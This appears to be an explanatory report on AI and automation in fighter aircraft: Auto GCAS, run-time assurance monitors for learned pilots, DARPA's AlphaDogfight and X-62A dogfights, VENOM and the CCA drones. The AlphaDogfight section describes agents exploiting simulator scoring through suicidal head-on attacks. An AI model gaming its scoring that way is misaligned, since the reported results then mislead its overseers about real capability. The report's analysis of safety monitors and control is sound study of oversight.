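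The Air Force began using Auto GCAS on F-16s in autumn 2014 and on F-35s in 2019, seven years ahead of the original F-35 schedule. Asia Times reported that 92 percent of Air Force and Air National Guard F-35As had software that could run it by late July 2020, but that the system had not yet saved one. The Navy is about to put it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to a 2026 report in Aviation Week.

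The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count as 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli branch said the system had saved at least that many when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Counting some saves must require judging what the pilot would have done without help, but there is little doubt about a save when the pilot was an unconscious student in a steep dive.

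The counts leave out the occasions when Auto GCAS was unavailable. In May 2023 an F-16 taking off in cloud and rain in South Korea lost part of its electrical power after 11 seconds. Within half a minute the navigation system and Auto GCAS had both failed, and the pilot could not start an automatic recovery manually either. His main and standby horizon displays disagreed. He ejected at 710 feet, and the jet crashed in a field, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024). Auto GCAS is meant to help disoriented pilots, but it needs the navigation data that this pilot had lost. Acting on bad data could be worse than doing nothing, because if the software wrongly calculated that the jet was upside down, it could roll the jet over and pull it into the ground.

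F-16 pilots have also had unwanted activations during hard split-S turns, in which the aircraft rolls upside down and pulls through a half loop to come out lower and facing the other way. Partway through the loop, continuing to pull can use less height than rolling upright first, but the F-16 software assumed the aircraft would roll first. The F-35 version can instead predict and fly a recovery that keeps pulling.

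In the tests Peticolas and colleagues describe, F-35 recoveries tended to start early by the 1.5-second standard. Only 43 percent began with 1.5 seconds or less to spare, and one began with about five seconds. The software had predicted less than 1.5 seconds each time, but the aircraft pulled out better than the software had modeled. Recovering early is safer than recovering late, though some of those recoveries might annoy a pilot. According to the Department of Defense, a test squadron works on fixes for problems that turn up in service.

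### Why pilots came to accept it

Fighter pilots were among those who opposed the system at first, according to Space Daily's *NASA-Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot In Fourth Confirmed Rescue*. It began as a safety device for other flight tests, but testers noticed that it might be more useful than what they were testing.

Pilots came to accept Auto GCAS partly because its task is so narrow. It performs one manoeuvre for a few seconds, at a point when an alert pilot would already have performed it, so an alert pilot should almost never disagree with it. Pilots also learn the same manoeuvre in training, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity strongly improved pilots' opinion of the system.

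The results are also easy to check, because it is clear whether the aircraft hit the ground and the system records data on every activation. Engineers wrote the rules that the code follows, and they could verify the F-16's single recovery manoeuvre before anyone relied on it. When something went wrong in the split-S, they could find the assumption responsible and change it. If a neural network had pulled up at the wrong moment, they would probably have had to retrain it and repeat all the tests.

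A false fly-up is also relatively harmless in peacetime, but it might be very dangerous in a dogfight, because a jet that suddenly levels its wings and pulls up is an easy target. This is another reason for the off switch.

### Run-time assurance for a learned pilot

Run-time assurance uses a monitor and a backup manoeuvre, as Auto GCAS does, with any controller that engineers cannot fully check. In Auto GCAS, that controller is the human pilot. The monitor and backup manoeuvre can work in much the same way if a neural network replaces the pilot.

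At each moment the aircraft is in some state *x*, which includes its height, speed and attitude. The learned pilot proposes a command *u*<sub>L</sub>, and the backup controller would give the command *u*<sub>B</sub>. A model *F*(*x*, *u*) predicts the state a fraction of a second later. *S* is the set of safe states, those from which the backup can keep the aircraft within its limits indefinitely. The rule is then:

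- if *F*(*x*, *u*<sub>L</sub>) is in *S*, fly *u*<sub>L</sub>;
- otherwise, fly *u*<sub>B</sub>.

The monitor lets a learned command through if and only if it leads to a safe state, meaning one from which a safe recovery is still possible. The backup by definition keeps the aircraft in safe states, so an aircraft that starts in a safe state stays in one.

*S* is smaller than the set of states that currently obey the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything, but it is no longer safe because braking cannot stop it in time.

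The monitor does not depend on how the learned pilot works, so engineers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again. This would ease the updating problem that Wood and Hamilton describe, at least for the limits the monitor enforces. A working monitor should also have kept the AlphaDogfight agent above its altitude floor in every fight, without any change to the network. It would not have made the agent a better fighter, though, and Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers using run-time assurance still need some confidence in the main controller.

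### A dive towards a 5,000-foot floor

Suppose a learned pilot has put an uncrewed jet into a wings-level dive at 30 degrees and 800 feet per second, and the limit is a floor of 5,000 feet. The backup is a 5 g pull-up. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give simplified equations for wings-level flight. If the speed stays constant and the full pull begins at once, integrating them gives the height lost before the jet is level:

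height lost = (*V*² / *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*) / (*n* − 1)]

*V* is the speed, *g* is 32.2 feet per second squared, *n* is the strength of the pull in g, and *γ* is the dive angle. With these numbers, the pull-up uses 655 feet of altitude. Allowing one second for the pull to take effect adds 400 feet, so a recovery needs 1,055 feet.

The monitor checks ten times a second, and the jet descends 40 feet between checks. The learned pilot keeps commanding the dive.

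| Height now | Height at the next check | Lowest point if recovery starts then | Command flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,100 ft | 6,060 ft | 5,005 ft | Learned pilot's |
| 6,060 ft | 6,020 ft | 4,965 ft | Backup |

The backup takes over at 6,060 feet, and the jet stops descending at 5,005. An alarm set to go off at the floor would have been a thousand feet too late. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, a recovery needs about 3,030 feet, so the backup would have to take over above 8,000.

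These figures are only as accurate as the model. If the jet is carrying heavy weapons and can manage only 4 g, the recovery that begins at 6,060 feet bottoms out at about 4,790, some 200 feet below the floor, even though the monitor followed its rule correctly. Designers add buffers for this reason. Slow sensor data has a similar effect, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning in physical systems, warns that it can invalidate a safety guarantee.

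### Guardrails on a modified F-16

A hard switch between controllers can be rough. If the learned pilot keeps pushing against the limit, control may switch back and forth between it and the backup. Auto GCAS partly avoids this by continuing its recovery maneuver until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

Singletary and colleagues tried a gentler method, called Guardrails, on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing experimental controls. Their software blends the two commands:

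command flown = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

When the aircraft is far from any limit, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. *λ* rises towards 1 as the margin for a safe recovery shrinks. The backup maneuver in these tests was a level 180-degree turn, which works for the edge of a permitted area as well as for a floor or ceiling.

In September 2024 the team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights, with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. In one scenario he tried to fly below the 18,700-foot floor and above the 22,700-foot ceiling. The jet stayed between them, and the pilot always kept some control. In others he dived while banking towards the edge of the permitted area, and Guardrails kept the jet inside.

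The tests did show some minor problems. The jet bobbed up and down near the floor while the pilot tried to fly lower, and Guardrails began to intervene quite far above the floor. Measured g-forces exceeded their limits by fractions of a g because the software limited the command it sent and used a simplified model of how the aircraft would respond. The team could have damped the bobbing by taking more control from the pilot, but it chose not to.

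Fourteen scenarios are too few to establish a low failure rate, so most of the assurance has to come from the mathematics and the quality of the model. A human was flying throughout. The method should also work for a learned agent, since it does not depend on who issues the command, but these flights did not test that. Learned agents have flown the same aircraft with safety pilots aboard.

Limits can also conflict. If a jet is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area, one design described by Hobbs and colleagues avoids the ground first and may then cross the boundary. That order is surely right over a test range. It might also be right near a hostile border, but someone has to decide that in advance.

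### What a monitor cannot check

Hobbs and colleagues write each safety limit as an inequality on the aircraft's state. For two aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres apart, it is simply

distance − 30 ≥ 0

Instruments can measure the distance, and the backup maneuver is to turn away. Limits on minimum altitude, maximum g and the edges of a permitted area work the same way, each with a quantity that instruments can measure and a backup maneuver.

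Weapons release has an even simpler backup, which is not to fire, though that too can get people killed if a missile is on its way. The inequality is the difficult part, because no comparable formula separates lawful targets from unlawful ones, and no instrument measures lawfulness the way an altimeter measures altitude. Lawfulness depends on what the contact is, what it is being used for, who is nearby and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain.

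An engineer could write a formal-looking rule, such as one requiring that the probability of the contact being civilian stay below one in a thousand. But if that probability comes from the same learned classifier that labelled the contact hostile, the monitor relies on the component it is supposed to check. If the classifier wrongly gives an airliner a very low probability of being civilian, the monitor will allow the shot.

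Monitors can still block weapon launches outside a set area or time window, or near a listed hospital, provided the coordinates are right. They can also block any launch that lacks a recorded human approval for that particular track. The software would then partly enforce having a "human in the loop," though it would not catch a mistaken approval.

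## Learned pilots in the X-62A and VENOM F-16s

DARPA started its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019 to automate dogfighting, close combat in which pilots can see each other's aircraft. In 2023, software trained in simulation flew a real F-16 against one flown by a human. DARPA also set out to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" how far pilots trust such software. It hoped pilots would eventually leave the close fighting to a machine and command several aircraft at once.

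Dogfighting is rare in modern air war, but it was a suitable test for learned pilots. Aviation Week's *DARPA* quotes Tim Grayson, who ran the responsible DARPA office, calling it "a closed-world problem" that an algorithm can learn well. It is also dangerous enough to be a serious test of trust. Valpiani, who headed the Air Force Test Pilot School before joining DARPA, cited dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

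### The AlphaDogfight Trials

ACE began with a simulated dogfighting competition, the AlphaDogfight Trials, which ran from late 2019 to August 2020. Falco, an agent from Heron Systems, won, and the Lockheed Martin agent described earlier came second. Heron was a small company and not a traditional Pentagon supplier.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the event. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who worked on it there, describe the set-up in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. DARPA picked eight teams, and the laboratory gave them opponents to practise against. The easiest, Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed. A harder one identified the stage of the fight and flew a scripted manoeuvre to match. The hardest was trained by self-play, in which a new agent fights a library of frozen older versions of itself and faces the stronger ones more often. The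 new agent joins the library once it wins often enough.

Heron's agents improved quickly. A week before the first trial, in November 2019, they were still bad at flying the aircraft. In the early trials they dropped below the minimum altitude almost half the time when they started on the defensive, lead developer Benjamin Bell told Aviation Week. By the following August, Heron had trained Falco for about five weeks in total, against a league of 102 other agents and on at least four billion training examples.

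Falco won its semi-final by 17 kills to 2 and beat Lockheed's agent in the final by 16 to 4. It then faced an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Falco won all five of their fights, which began from neutral positions and took about ten minutes in total. Most ended in quick kills as the two aircraft first passed each other. In the last fight, Banger held out longer by manoeuvring hard and descending to the minimum altitude, where Heron's earlier agents had often failed, but Falco stayed above the limit and won.

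Five straight wins are limited evidence on their own, because a pilot with a 45 percent chance of winning each fight would lose all five about one time in twenty. But Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the same course five to none, and luck is unlikely to explain both results.

### What the simulator gave the machine

The simulator gives more reason for doubt than the sample size. Falco, like Lockheed's agent, had exact data on both aircraft, and DeMay and colleagues list this "perfect state information" among the trials' unrealistic features. A human pilot has to keep the opponent in sight during hard turns. The organisers partly compensated for this with a virtual-reality headset that showed an icon pointing towards the opponent when it was out of the pilot's view.

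The simulator also scored hits automatically, as it did for Lockheed's agent, so Heron did not have to teach Falco when to fire. Bell said training data for that decision would have been "really sparse".

The simulated fights also ignored training safety rules, which forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or take nearly head-on gunshots. Colonel Dan Javorsek, then ACE's manager, said both aircraft were breaking these limits "routinely". Banger thought that habits he had formed under these rules held him back, and that the AI exploited this. An air force could drop the rules in war, but keeping a distance is useful in combat too because, as the investigative news organisation the Center for Public Integrity points out, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

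An aircraft that finished a fight with almost no health left was scored as a winner, the same as one that finished unharmed. Pope and colleagues report that their agent usually lost to Falco in the first nose-to-nose exchange, and that Falco generally had only a little health left afterward. If two real jets exchanged cannon fire head on, both could easily go down, so a squadron that fought this way would quickly lose its aircraft even if it won its fights.

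Lockheed's agent scored 7 percent more shots than Falco in that final, but from further away, where each shot did less damage. Inside 800 feet it tended to stop attacking and position itself for the next pass. The team suspected this came from its training method, which gave both aircraft ten times their normal health to create more shooting practice. Giving up a shot for a better position makes sense in those longer fights, but in the competition the fight often ended before the agent could benefit from the better position.

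Some conditions favoured the human. Banger sat in an ordinary chair, so he avoided the physical strain of turns in a real jet, which would not have affected the software. He could change tactics between fights, but the rules barred the agents from learning during the event.

Javorsek said in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) that the AI had consistently beaten a human pilot "in this limited environment". In slides published through the NDIA, an association of defence companies, an ACE manager credited AI with outperforming people in "aspects of air combat" and called the human's place on the loop "debatable". These limited claims about AI's performance seem fair, because Falco showed superb aim and manoeuvring but the trials tested nothing else.

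### From the simulator into a real F-16

ACE planned to try its agents on small uncrewed aircraft first. In 2021 Johns Hopkins APL expected an AI to fly an L-39 jet trainer against real adversaries in late 2023 and 2024. The programme instead skipped the small aircraft and went straight to a full-size fighter. Its next manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said this saved a year or more.

That fighter was the X-62A, also called VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Test Pilot School has long used because engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft. This made it unusually suitable for AI agents that had only flown a simulated jet. In a DARPA video quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Lockheed's lead flight controls engineer, Que Harris, said the agents could send their commands "as if they were sending commands into the simulated model".

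Moving an agent from the simulator to the aircraft went roughly like this:

1. Developers trained it by reinforcement learning, over what Hefron described as "billions" of simulations.
2. They added limits that the simulated fights had lacked. Early agents beat human pilots without any rule against overloading the airframe, and they had not learned the training rules either, according to Defense News (2024).
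3. Once the agent routinely behaved safely in simulation, engineers loaded it into the X-62A, sometimes from a laptop beside the aircraft and sometimes after take-off.
4. The agent flew against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, and only later against a real aircraft.
5. Engineers fed data from the flights back into the simulator and trained the agent further.

The last step matters because the simulator was wrong in places. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Hefron says the first flights, in December 2022, brought no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He did not say what they were. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the Associated Press that until you actually fly, "it's all guesswork".

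EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory flew agents that month. Shield AI had bought Heron, the company behind Falco, in 2021. According to The Aviationist (2026), ACE shared 12 flights between 1 and 16 December with an Air Force Research Laboratory programme that was testing its own agents.

The agents flew under a safety system more than two decades older than they were. Its "safety trips" monitor over 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the jet approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. This resembles the run-time assurance described earlier, except that the backup is partly a person. Engineers left the trips unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for AI. Gray called the agents "completely unproven robots", yet he rated every test flight as "low risk", meaning no riskier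 than flying an F-16 normally.

Both descriptions are believable. A good monitor can make a flight safe even when nobody knows what the software will do. In that case, much of the safety comes from the monitor, and a future aircraft without safety pilots would need something else to take control after the monitor trips.

### The first dogfight against a human pilot

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for about two weeks. The AI began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is probably the two jets' closing speed, at which they would cover 2,000 feet in just over a second. A safety pilot could do little about a mistake at that distance, so the protection had to be in place beforehand, through the planned separation, the software's limits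 and the gradual build-up.

Two pilots sat in the X-62A, watching its systems and switching between agents to compare them. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. A speaker in DARPA's video said the agents never broke the training rules. This was an improvement on AlphaDogfight, whose agents constantly broke the same kind of rule.

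But a pilot's switch and an automatic trip are different safeguards. Gray said that after a safety trip things still look bad at first "but then they slowly get better", so he had presumably been through some, though perhaps not in these dogfights. The announcement that the switch went unused did not include a count of automatic trips, which would better indicate how close the agents came to their limits.

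The programme reported making 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023 and changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Air & Space Forces Magazine understood that all 21 flights came before the dogfights, but Defense News included September in the period of the flights.

Hefron and Valpiani declined to say who won, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Hefron also argued that the score would not reflect what the team had tested. This is a reasonable argument, since the purpose was to show that engineers could test such agents safely. But because the result was withheld, the September flights provide no public evidence that AI fights better than people.

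### Kendall's flight

Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A's front seat on 2 May 2024, with a safety pilot behind him. The X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. Copp reported speeds above 550 miles per hour and turns at five times the force of gravity (*An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against*, 2024). The jets came within 1,000 feet of each other, half the distance announced for September 2023.

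Official accounts differ slightly about how much the AI did. According to the U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*, neither man touched the controls "throughout several test runs". Hatch and Kozaitis, in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, say that neither touched them during the entire flight. The narrower claim is safer to rely on, because the broader one would also cover take-off and landing.

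Kendall disclosed more about the results than the programme had. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In F-16 Dogfight, AI and Human Pilots Are ‘Roughly an Even Fight’* that three versions of the AI flew in about 10 to 12 situations against a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, and that it was "roughly an even fight". He thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot but that the technology was "not quite ready yet", according to Federal News Network's *AI and human pilots were ‘roughly even’ during latest tests*.

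A month earlier, Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, had told The War Zone that his company's fighter AI won 99.9 percent of its engagements. He did not specify the opponents or whether the fights were simulated. His statement and Kendall's can both be accurate, but Kendall's is about a real aircraft and an experienced human. We still can't conclude much from it, because if the AI won six of twelve fights, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 21 to 79 percent, even if the three versions were equally good.

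After landing, Kendall said that he would trust the still-learning AI to decide whether to launch weapons, and that there would always be human oversight when weapons are used. The flight offered little support for his confidence about weapons, because the AI had no weapons to launch and faced only one aircraft, which everyone knew was the opponent. Such a flight can show that the software flies smoothly and aggressively without scaring its passenger, but not whether it would refrain from firing on an airliner.

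### What stayed with people

Measured against the seven tasks of a fighter, ACE handed over little beyond flying.

| Task | AlphaDogfight | X-62A dogfights |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the aircraft flying | AI, in simulation | AI, within the safety trips |
| Manoeuvring | AI | AI |
| Running sensors | None; the simulator supplied exact data | Not the AI's job; it received "perfect" information |
| Identifying a contact | Nothing to identify | People had arranged the opponent in advance |
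| Choosing a target | Only one available | Only one available |
| Releasing a weapon | Automatic scoring | No live weapons |
| Breaking off | Simulator rules | Test limits, safety trips and the pilots |

Valpiani confirmed in a July 2026 interview with Aerospace America that agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information and worked with simulations instead of live sensors. The opponent in September 2023 was a real aircraft, so it presumably transmitted its position to the X-62A.

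More recent work on the X-62A has stayed within these limits. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes Have Remy, a project in which the company and Test Pilot School students developed agents to evade missiles, a task that involves no decision to attack anyone. The students flew the agents through more than 100 test points, and Lockheed reported "robust sim-to-real transfer".

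### What two dozen flights can show

According to Copp, the X-62A flew about two dozen AI dogfights between the first one and Kendall's ride. If none of them had a particular failure, such as a breach of the minimum separation, how rare can we conclude that failure is?

Let *p* be the chance of the failure on each flight. The chance of *n* flights in a row without it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5 percent, since any higher rate would probably have shown itself:

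*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

With *n* = 24 this gives a bound of 0.117, or about 12 percent, and lowering it much further would take many more flights. An agent that broke the separation rule on one flight in twenty would have about a 29 percent chance of completing 24 flights without a violation.

| Flights without the failure | 95% upper bound on its rate per flight |
|---|---|
| 24 | 12% |
| 299 | 1% |
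| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The X-62A made its two dozen flights in about eight months. At that pace, it would take roughly eight years to reach the 1 percent threshold and most of a century to reach the next threshold.

The 12 percent bound is too low, because the formula assumes that all the flights tested the same software, and engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily in 2023. If four versions had flown six flights each, the bound for each version would be 39 percent. If all 24 flights had used different versions, the bound for the latest would be 95 percent, so its one clean flight would rule out almost nothing.

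An update usually leaves most of a program unchanged, so flights with earlier versions are some evidence about the current one. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the change could have introduced the failure in question. Engineers can sometimes rule this out for ordinary code, but doing so is much harder for a retrained neural network, because training can alter every number in it at once. The two Lockheed agents illustrate the risk, since they differed by one day of training and only one of them stayed above the altitude floor in every test fight.

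Counting dogfights instead of flights makes the record look better: if each flight included ten dogfights, 24 flights would give 240, and the bound would be about 1.2 percent per dogfight. But ten dogfights on one afternoon share the same software, opponent and weather, so they provide less evidence than ten on different days. These bounds also apply only to conditions like those in the tests, which were held over a desert range with an opponent who had agreed to take part.

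Simulation can provide the missing volume, and ACE used it for this. A million simulated fights with frozen software would put a very low bound on failures in the simulator. Whether that bound holds in the air depends on how well the simulator matches the aircraft, which only flying can test. It probably makes sense to use live flights mainly to check the simulator's predictions, then freeze the agent and fly that version as often as the budget allows.

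Nobody has settled how much of this evidence would be enough. In 2024 Valpiani said that neither civil nor military authorities had a "pathway to certify machine learning agents for flight critical systems".

### Measuring whether pilots trust the AI

DARPA's plan for the cockpit depended on pilots being willing to let the AI fly without watching it constantly. An AI saves a pilot no work if she supervises it so closely that she might as well fly the jet herself, but if she never checks it, she will miss its mistakes. General Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, warned that fighter pilots would resist uncrewed wingmen unless they were completely satisfied that the aircraft were safe to fly with, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

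So ACE tried to measure trust from behaviour. Test pilots flew in L-29s, old two-seat jet trainers that the University of Iowa had fitted with sensors to record pilots' physical responses. The experiments studied pilots who leave the dogfight to an AI while managing the larger battle from the cockpit. Researchers wanted to know whether pilots trusted the AI or were "conversely taking over controls", as Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat* put it. SoarTech, which had also competed in AlphaDogfight, led the first phase. It modelled trust using pilots' interactions with the system and their physical responses, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*.

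The next step was to compare that trust with what the software could do. If an AI needs its pilot to take over in five fights out of a hundred, a pilot who takes over in forty trusts it too little and gets less of her own work done, while one who never takes over trusts it too much. A pilot who takes over five times may still have picked the wrong five, so researchers have to know when the AI was actually in trouble, which is easier in a simulator than in real flight. ACE held a trust event in simulators in January 2023 and planned calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year.

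Smith and Schnell's *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, a study that ACE partly funded, found that pilots performed their tasks better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower mental workload with a system for calibrating their attention. The gain in performance is the most reassuring result, because higher trust by itself would be bad if the AI were unreliable.

The finding also makes the September 2023 record a little harder to interpret. Safety pilots may never take over because the AI is very good, or because they have become comfortable with one that has not failed yet. Test pilots have good reason to relax when hundreds of automatic limits protect them, but an operational pilot would need to know which of those limits her own aircraft has.

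### VENOM and the switch in the cockpit

The X-62A is a single, heavily modified aircraft, so it cannot fly in a team of X-62As or make thousands of flights. The Air Force and DARPA therefore converted six F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida under the Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM) programme.

Each jet gets an add-on kit that connects AI agents to its flight controls and mission systems without altering the F-16's core software. The kit lets an agent move the control surfaces and set the engine's thrust, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*. A cockpit switch moves control between the pilot and the AI. Leaving the core software alone is sensible because a pilot who takes back control gets an F-16 that handles normally.

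Before the first flight, testers planned ground checks. These included making sure that the AI's commands could not push the jet outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and loads at which it can safely fly. A test pilot would also try the aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator, ready to override them, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force advances VENOM programme to test autonomous capabilities on modified F-16s*.

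Human pilots first flew the modified jets in June 2026 to check that the new equipment had not made them unsafe. In July, a test pilot took off, gave control to the AI software and took it back to land. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the pilot was ready to take over at any time. The flights were a milestone mainly for the equipment, since the X-62A had flown harder manoeuvres under AI control three years before.

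VENOM's agents have to work with "exactly the same sensors" as other F-16s in the fleet, Valpiani told Aerospace America, and with the same communications and gaps in knowledge as a human pilot. He said all previous research had used some kind of simulation to stand in for what a pilot really experiences. VENOM would therefore give a learned system part of a new task in flight, running sensors. Weapons remain simulated in the plan, and the agents will practise shots using the fleet's models of how missiles fly.

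### Why a team beyond visual range is harder than a dogfight

The VENOM jets are the test aircraft for Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), the DARPA programme that follows ACE. Through AIR, DARPA aims to produce software that decides how several aircraft fight together beyond visual range. According to its *AIR* page, the agency will develop the software on crewed F-16s and then transfer it to an uncrewed combat aircraft. DARPA has put more than $132 million into the programme.

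The plan follows a human pilot's training. Agents start with dogfights and then fight one opponent at growing distances, until neither side can see the other. They then move to two against two and finally four against four. Valpiani said a new human pilot takes perhaps one to two years to become proficient at four against four. The agents will also face electronic warfare at some stage. In August 2026, Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* described the programme as moving from single-aircraft baseline flights towards these larger formations.

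Sensors locate aircraft less precisely at longer range. If a sensor gives a contact's direction to within half a degree, it can place an aircraft 2,000 feet away to within about 17 feet. At 40 miles, the same error is more than 1,800 feet, and two fighters flying close together might look like one. Falco never faced this problem because it always had its opponent's exact position. An agent in AIR has to decide what is probably out there, act on that judgment, and change its plan when the next radar return contradicts that judgment.

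The enemy will also try to make the available information less reliable, by jamming a radar or by flying so that a real attack looks like a feint. A learned agent gets used to the deceptions in its training. Simulated opponents can use only the tricks that developers programmed or that other agents discovered, and a real air force has good reason to keep its best tricks secret until a war.

Teamwork adds the problem of dividing up targets. If four jets each pick one of four opponents, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible combinations, and only 24 of them cover every opponent. The jets have to coordinate on one of those 24 even when some of their messages fail to arrive. They also have to avoid each other, manage a limited number of missiles and follow the safety rules.

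Developers can train agents for this with a score, but a good score is hard to write for a team. If a group wins, developers have to decide how to divide the credit between the jet that fired and the one that distracted the enemy. Dantas and colleagues note that even when researchers train bigger groups, each agent earns a separate reward that doesn't reflect how its ally is doing. This training encourages an agent to protect its wingman only if doing so happens to raise its own score. AlphaDogfight's agents learned to attack head on, which suggests that teamwork is unlikely to emerge by itself.

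All this has to run in simulation first, which is slow. Pope and colleagues could run only 21 simulated fights at a time on a computer with 64 processors and eight graphics chips, and some of their networks trained for a month. That was for two aircraft, with one physics model each and no sensors. Eight aircraft with radars, jammers and missiles in flight need far more computing for every simulated second. Simplifying the sensors makes the simulation faster, but Dantas and colleagues argue that more of what an agent learns carries over to the real aircraft, sensors and weapons when the simulation matches them more closely. So developers have to choose between more practice fights and more realistic ones. DARPA says AIR still has to improve both how quickly models are developed and how well they predict reality.

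The sample-size problem also affects the test flights, and it is worse there. A dogfight has a few dozen sensible starting positions, but a four-against-four fight has vastly more possible setups because formations, missile loads, jamming levels and lost radio links can all vary. A clean record in one kind of fight is weak evidence about the others. Six jets will collect flights faster than one, but each four-against-four exercise needs several of them at once.

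Valpiani, who managed AIR until the end of July 2026, expected AI to help people cope with combat beyond visual range, but said "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI". The flights are meant to test how well agents work under what he called "uncertainty, deception and degradation", and they could answer much of the question about performance. Trust in a weapon also depends on how it identifies targets, which is hard to test on a range where every aircraft, including those playing the enemy, belongs to the exercise.

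After the flights, DARPA plans to pass the agents to the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. Its jets will have no cockpit, so no pilot will be aboard to flip the switch.

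## Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the decision to fire

The Air Force has ordered two models of Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) into production, General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. (The Y marks a prototype, and the production models are the FQ-42 and FQ-44.) Both are jets without cockpits that will fly with crewed fighters such as the F-35, and each launched an air-to-air missile over the California desert in 2026. The Air Force promises that only a person will decide when they fire. That person will be on the ground or in another aircraft, so keeping the promise requires a working radio link and enough time to use it.

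### The two aircraft

The YFQ-42A began flight tests in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A two months later, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). Anduril's YFQ-44A was originally a drone meant to play the enemy in pilot training, and it carries its missiles under the wings. The YFQ-42A can also carry them in an internal bay, which helps keep it hard to detect on radar. Rogoway argues in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026) that this could decide whether a drone survives at the leading edge of a battle.

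In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies, but it has not disclosed the programme's cost or how many aircraft each company will build. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said at the time that the goal was more than 150 aircraft before the end of the decade. Rogoway reports a target of at least 500 by 2032. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, said in June that the drones cost a third as much as an F-35A. At the F-35A price in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), that is about $28 million each.

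The Air Force awarded the contracts a few weeks before either drone had fired a missile, and about a month after the YFQ-42A had returned to flight following a crash. It was therefore committing to airframes before it had much evidence of how they would perform as weapons. This is less risky because the software that determines how the drones fight can be changed without changing the aircraft.

### Software that the Air Force can swap

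The CCA programme separates flight autonomy from mission autonomy, so different companies can supply them. GA-ASI, the General Atomics subsidiary that builds the YFQ-42A, trained the drone's "autonomy core" over more than five years of flights with the MQ-20 Avenger, an older jet drone. Collins Aerospace, part of the defence company RTX, then provided mission software called Sidekick. Engineers connected Sidekick to the flight control system, according to UAS Vision's *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone with Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*.

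The connection follows the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard for how mission software and aircraft exchange data. In an intercept, for example, the mission software might send a heading, an altitude and a speed that would put the jet in position to shoot. The flight software would work out how to move the control surfaces, and could reject a turn that would overload the wings. Another company's mission software can run on the same aircraft if it follows the standard. Helfrich said the approach proves that the Air Force is "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor".

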